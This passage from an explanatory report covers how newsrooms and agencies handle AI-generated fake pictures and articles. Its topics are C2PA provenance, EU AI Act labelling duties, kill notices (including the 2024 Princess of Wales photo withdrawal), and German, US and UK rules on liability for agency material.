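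ANP could instead have sorted incoming pictures by whether they had a camera's signature. But even if half did, it would have had about 30,000 a day left to inspect.

An editor at RTL or Der Spiegel who opened the file would most likely have found no C2PA record, as with nearly every other picture that day. The missing record would have suggested a fake only if genuine pictures from Iran usually came with one.

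C2PA would therefore have stopped the SalamPix pictures only if someone had refused unsigned ones, and in March 2026 that would have meant doing without most pictures of the war. A picture desk could start by asking only its own staff and regular freelancers, who can buy the right equipment, for camera-signed originals. It could then use the time this saves to check pictures from suppliers it knows less well.

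The EBU (2025) treats detecting fakes and authenticating genuine material as complementary. Provenance records might have helped ANP combine the two after Belga's warning. ANP could have cleared any SalamPix pictures that had reliable camera records and focused its forensic work on the others.

### What EU law requires

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to mark their output, whether text, pictures, audio or video, in a form that software can read. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to give generators already on the market some extra time to comply. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user puts in, so a lightly retouched photo may legally go unmarked.

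People who use AI systems professionally must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines broadly enough to include a realistic picture of an event that never happened. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Most newspapers are exempt from the text rule because it doesn't apply when the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

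An editor in Brussels who edits a column drafted by a chatbot can therefore publish it without a label. The exception doesn't cover pictures, so the same editor couldn't generate a realistic image of a street battle and run it unlabelled, even if a colleague had reviewed it first. The duty to disclose falls on whoever used the AI system, not on a newspaper that unknowingly buys the image. For the SalamPix pictures, that was probably somebody in Iran, where the EU can do little to enforce the duty.

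The law also covers only AI content, leaving genuine photographs unmarked. AFP's head of video, quoted by 久遠, wants to watermark all content, whether or not AI made it. That would give editors positive evidence that a picture is real, so they wouldn't have to infer it from a missing AI label. It would also require the publishers in Metawatch's sample to stop discarding that evidence.

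## How is a fake withdrawn, and who is answerable for it?

A newspaper that unknowingly buys an AI-made picture still has to remove it after finding out, and may have to answer to anyone the picture has harmed.

An agency can delete a bad picture from its own database, but not the copies its clients have downloaded. It therefore sends them a kill notice, an instruction to stop using the picture and take it down. In one 2024 notice, AFP told clients that a photograph "may no longer be used in any manner" and asked them to remove it immediately from all their online services. Each client then has to find its own copies.

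### The Princess of Wales photograph

That notice concerned a photograph of the Princess of Wales and her three children, which Kensington Palace released on 10 March 2024. The palace said Prince William had taken it. The princess had not appeared in public since December, so people on social media studied the picture and soon noticed inconsistencies. AP issued the first kill notice within hours, according to the NZ Herald, and four other agencies followed.

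| Agency | When it withdrew the picture | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| AP | Sunday, before the others | "It appears that the source has manipulated the image" |
| Reuters | Sunday | A "post-publication review"; its picture editors said part of a child's sleeve did not line up |
| AFP | Sunday | "An editorial issue" in one notice, an altered picture in another |
| Getty Images | Sunday | Manipulation of the image |
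| PA Media | Monday morning | The palace had not answered its questions |

Most of these details come from Tobitt's *Kate apologises after five news agencies withdraw manipulated family photo* (2024). The second AFP notice and Getty's reason come from DW's *Kate photo*.

The agencies did not say the scene was invented. AP said the picture did not meet its photo standards, but that there was "no suggestion the image was fake". Those standards allow cropping and small adjustments of tone, but not removing red eye. The princess apologised on the Monday and said she occasionally experimented with editing, "like many amateur photographers". The Conversation points out that the withdrawal did not mean anyone had used AI. An editor who receives a kill notice should therefore read the reason before telling readers that a picture was fake.

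On Sunday PA, the British national agency, reported the concerns and said it was seeking urgent clarification from the palace, but unlike the others it left the picture available overnight. That was fair to the palace, but it gave PA's clients more time to publish a picture that PA already had reason to doubt.

AFP had also asked the palace for the original, unedited photograph before sending its notice, according to Mediaite's *Kensington Palace No Longer ‘Trusted Source’ At AFP*. The palace later said it would not release it. AFP's news director, Phil Chetwynd, said the agency should never have validated the picture and no longer considered the palace a trusted source. He told staff to be more vigilant even with sources they trusted.

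### Where a kill notice fails

This recall was about as easy as a recall can be, because the picture was famous, it came from one known source, and all five agencies acted within about a day. But the palace had posted the picture on social media, where an agency's notice has no force. Press Gazette used the Instagram version to illustrate its report on the withdrawal.

A notice also reaches only the clients of the agency that sends it. When ANP withdrew its SalamPix pictures, Der Spiegel still had copies from other databases. Many agencies then blocked SalamPix or sent their own kill notices, according to Baig and Kietzmann. An outlet that had copied a picture from another website would have received none of these notices. A picture can therefore keep fooling newsrooms after fact-checkers have exposed it, as the Maduro cell picture did in Taiwan.

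A withdrawn picture may also remain in a newspaper's archive. If the newspaper saved the picture under its own file name, a search for the agency's reference number may not find it. An editor who never saw the withdrawal notice could then reuse the picture years later.

A newspaper cannot recall printed copies once they have been delivered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it had removed the summer supplement with the invented books from its publishing system, but subscribers still had their paper copies.

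### Why articles take longer

When a freelancer sells invented stories to two magazines, the magazines have no common supplier to warn them both. This helps explain why other titles kept articles by "Margaux Blanchard" online for three months after Wired removed its own. A syndicator can at least write to its customers. PeaceVoice, which sent out the "Bogus Bylines" column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", could ask editors to delete it but could not take it off their sites.

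Publishers also differ in what they leave online after withdrawing a piece. The Mississippi Free Press kept its fake columnist's page and headline but replaced the text with an editor's note, Tobitt reports. Anyone who follows an old link learns that the paper withdrew the column. If a publisher removes the page entirely, a reporter who finds a copy elsewhere can't tell why the original is missing.

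The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed its article by "Victoria Goldiee". Its editor, Joshua King, published an explanation and apologised in writing to the people quoted in the article.

Deleting an article is not always the best remedy, because if the facts are sound, readers learn more from a note than from a removal. Crikey removed its series by Jo Tarnawsky, who had used ChatGPT in editing. The Saturday Paper kept one of her articles online and added a note about her limited use of the chatbot, although its publisher also bans AI in its journalism.

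### What the German agency privilege protects

German law requires the media to check news before publication for truth, content and origin, with the care the circumstances demand. This duty generally also covers material from other people, including pictures from an advertising agency, according to the University of Greifswald's *Allgemeine privat- und medienrechtliche Anforderungen* (2026), a set of lecture notes on media law. An outlet that took enough care doesn't normally owe damages if the report later proves false.

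The agency privilege makes that standard much easier to meet. It is not written in any statute. Kaptur explains that German courts developed it over the past fifty years and that the Federal Constitutional Court affirmed it, because publishers could not report fully and quickly if they had to verify every item themselves. The privilege covers material from recognised agencies such as dpa, Reuters, AP and AFP, provided the outlet takes ordinary journalistic care.

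The protection has limits:

- It ends when the outlet has concrete reasons to doubt the material.
- A correction or kill notice from the agency obliges the outlet to remove the item quickly.
- The more a report could damage somebody's reputation, the more care the outlet must take, even with an agency's name on it.

A kill notice therefore matters legally whatever the contract says about it, because once it arrives, an editor can no longer use the excuse that the agency seemed reliable.

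In 1977 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a magazine's cover story about the failed attempt to bring down Chancellor Willy Brandt. The story relied on a telex signed "Gruß B." ("Regards, B."), sent from Switzerland to the national news agency, dpa. According to the telex, a man had deposited large sums in a Swiss bank for members of parliament who might change sides. The magazine did not know who had written it, and the court found a gross breach of the duty of care. The telex's arrival at dpa was no evidence that its claims were true.

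SalamPix's customers were in a better position, since they had a credit from established agencies and no obvious reason for doubt. But according to the Greifswald notes, the courts don't excuse an outlet from its duty because of time pressure it created itself, for instance by trying to beat its competitors.

According to the notes, editors also have only a limited ability to check whether a picture is true, for example when somebody has hidden a technical manipulation. That would help an outlet that missed a skilful fake, but it might help less with the SalamPix street scene and its gibberish writing. It is unclear how far a court would extend the privilege to picture databases that resell partners' work, since Kaptur's examples are all large news agencies with their own journalists.

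### American and British law

Under the traditional common law, a newspaper that repeated a libel could be liable for it even if it named its source. In 1933 a Florida court made an exception, which lawyers call the wire service defense, in *Layne v. Tribune Co.* The ruling, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Everything Old Is New Again, Part MDCCCXI* (2025), held that a newspaper did not commit libel merely by republishing a false but apparently authentic dispatch from "a generally recognized reliable source of daily news."

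In *Howe v. Detroit Free Press*, Virgil Howe sued the newspaper for printing a news wire article in which his son, the baseball player Steve Howe, said that his father's drinking had caused the family financial problems. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the newspaper escaped liability because it had reproduced a reputable agency's article without substantial change and there was no evidence that it knew of any falsehood.

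The reasoning is partly about fault. In Massachusetts, a private person who sues for libel must prove at least negligence. In *Appleby v. Daily Hampshire Gazette*, a case later decided by the state's Supreme Judicial Court, the trial judge ruled that a newspaper could not be negligent for reprinting a reputable wire service's article word for word, unless the article looked inherently improbable.

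The rule against substantial changes makes a newspaper that pastes in an agency story safer than one that rewrites it, even if the rewrite adds useful reporting. The Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense* warns that people who modify and comment on agency copy will probably lose the defense, and that some states don't recognise it at all. A newspaper that had AI reword its agency copy could also lose the defense. A site doesn't become a reputable agency by calling itself a "wire service", as Acutus did.

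Britain's Defamation Act 2013 has no specific defence for agency copy, but it protects a statement on a matter of public interest if the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. Relying on a good agency could help to show that the belief was reasonable. The Editors' Code, which covers most large British news organisations, says publishers "must take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information or images". A newspaper that ran the palace's photograph in good faith could argue that it had taken care, but the argument would be much weaker if the paper used the picture again after five agencies had withdrawn it.

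### Fakes that nobody can sue over

Many fabrications harm no particular person, and in Germany only somebody directly affected can bring a civil claim. The Greifswald notes cite a 1964 judgment and give the example of a false report about "the car industry" in general as one that gives nobody a claim. A reader deceived by SalamPix's aircraft carrier would have no claim against Der Spiegel, even if the magazine had been careless.

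Real people who are falsely said to have said or done something have the best legal claims. Even they may decide not to sue, since a court case can give the falsehood more publicity. Fortune (2025) reported that the novelist Min Jin Lee simply told her followers she had not written "Nightshade Market", one of the invented books.

It can also be hard to hold the first supplier responsible. In a decision published by Gesetze Bayern, the Bavarian state's legal database, a German court held that someone who had given a photograph to a picture agency was not liable for its resale or later publication. The case concerned the rights of the person pictured, not a fake, so it doesn't settle who would be liable for an AI-made photograph. But an outlet can't assume that liability automatically passes back up the supply chain.

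### The dispute after SalamPix

Outlets can try to settle liability by contract. Kaptur reports that some German magazines have begun asking agencies to sign letters accepting full liability if a fake gets through. Such a letter would not stop someone harmed by the fake from suing the magazine, but it could require the agency to reimburse the magazine's costs.

The magazines have a good argument. An agency chooses its partners and can ask them where their pictures come from, whereas a magazine sees only the credit. It is also cheaper for one agency to investigate a supplier than for 50 customers to do it separately. And agencies charge for pictures that customers expect to be real. If Abaca had known that it would have to pay for every SalamPix fake, it might have questioned the supplier more closely.

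Melcher, who has worked for picture agencies, thinks the letters are unfair. He argues that sharing responsibility gives everyone in the distribution chain a reason to check and leaves no one with more liability than they can bear, while making one company liable would weaken everyone else's incentive to check carefully. Under the letters, agencies would also be asked to underwrite the protection that the agency privilege already gives publishers.

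He adds that publishers are the ones embracing AI. In Bauernschmitt's survey, 56.6% of media buyers planned to use AI-generated pictures or video, up from 46.2% a year earlier. This argument is weaker, because a magazine that knowingly prints an AI illustration has not agreed to accept a false photograph of Tehran.

Sharing responsibility for fakes doesn't necessarily make every company check for them. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is fake, each published fake costs €10,000, and a check that would catch it costs €5. The expected loss is €10 per picture, so a company that bore all of it would save money by checking. If four companies split the loss equally, each would expect to lose €2.50, so none would save money by paying the full €5 for a check. SalamPix's pictures still reached readers after passing through several companies that each had some reason to check.

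Making the agency fully liable could also cause problems. A large agency can't examine every picture, so it would probably drop the suppliers it found hardest to verify, including honest photographers in Iran. The magazine could run a picture it doubted and make the agency pay if it turned out to be fake.

A narrower promise would avoid much of this by making each company liable for the mistakes it could prevent. The agency could accept liability if it removed a handout label, ignored a warning or failed to ask where a supplier got its pictures. The magazine would remain responsible for faults its own editors could see and for anything it published after a kill notice.

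### What the Sun-Times changed

The Chicago Sun-Times printed the summer reading list in a supplement without acknowledging that another company had made it. Tobitt reports that the paper then removed the section from its electronic edition and changed its rules for licensed editorial material. Such material must now meet the paper's own standards, which leaves the paper with more of the checking, and the paper must explicitly identify it as coming from a third party.

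Fortune reported that the paper was also reviewing its relationships with other content partners. These changes to the paper's own procedures don't show whether King Features accepted any new liability in its contract.

The other companies promised less. The Inquirer's editor, Gabriel Escobar, called the use of AI a serious breach of the paper's policies and said the Inquirer was looking at ways to improve its vetting of supplements. King Features stopped working with the freelancer and pointed to its existing ban on AI-made content.

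Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, wrote in an apology that the Sun-Times had become the "poster child" for what could go wrong with AI, "even though it wasn't our actual work" (Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*). Readers blamed the paper they had bought, and an agreement requiring King Features to pay would hardly have changed that.

Of the two new rules, labeling would have told readers that King Features supplied the guide, but only review by an editor could have kept the invented books out. At five minutes a page, an editor could have read all 64 pages in a little over five hours.
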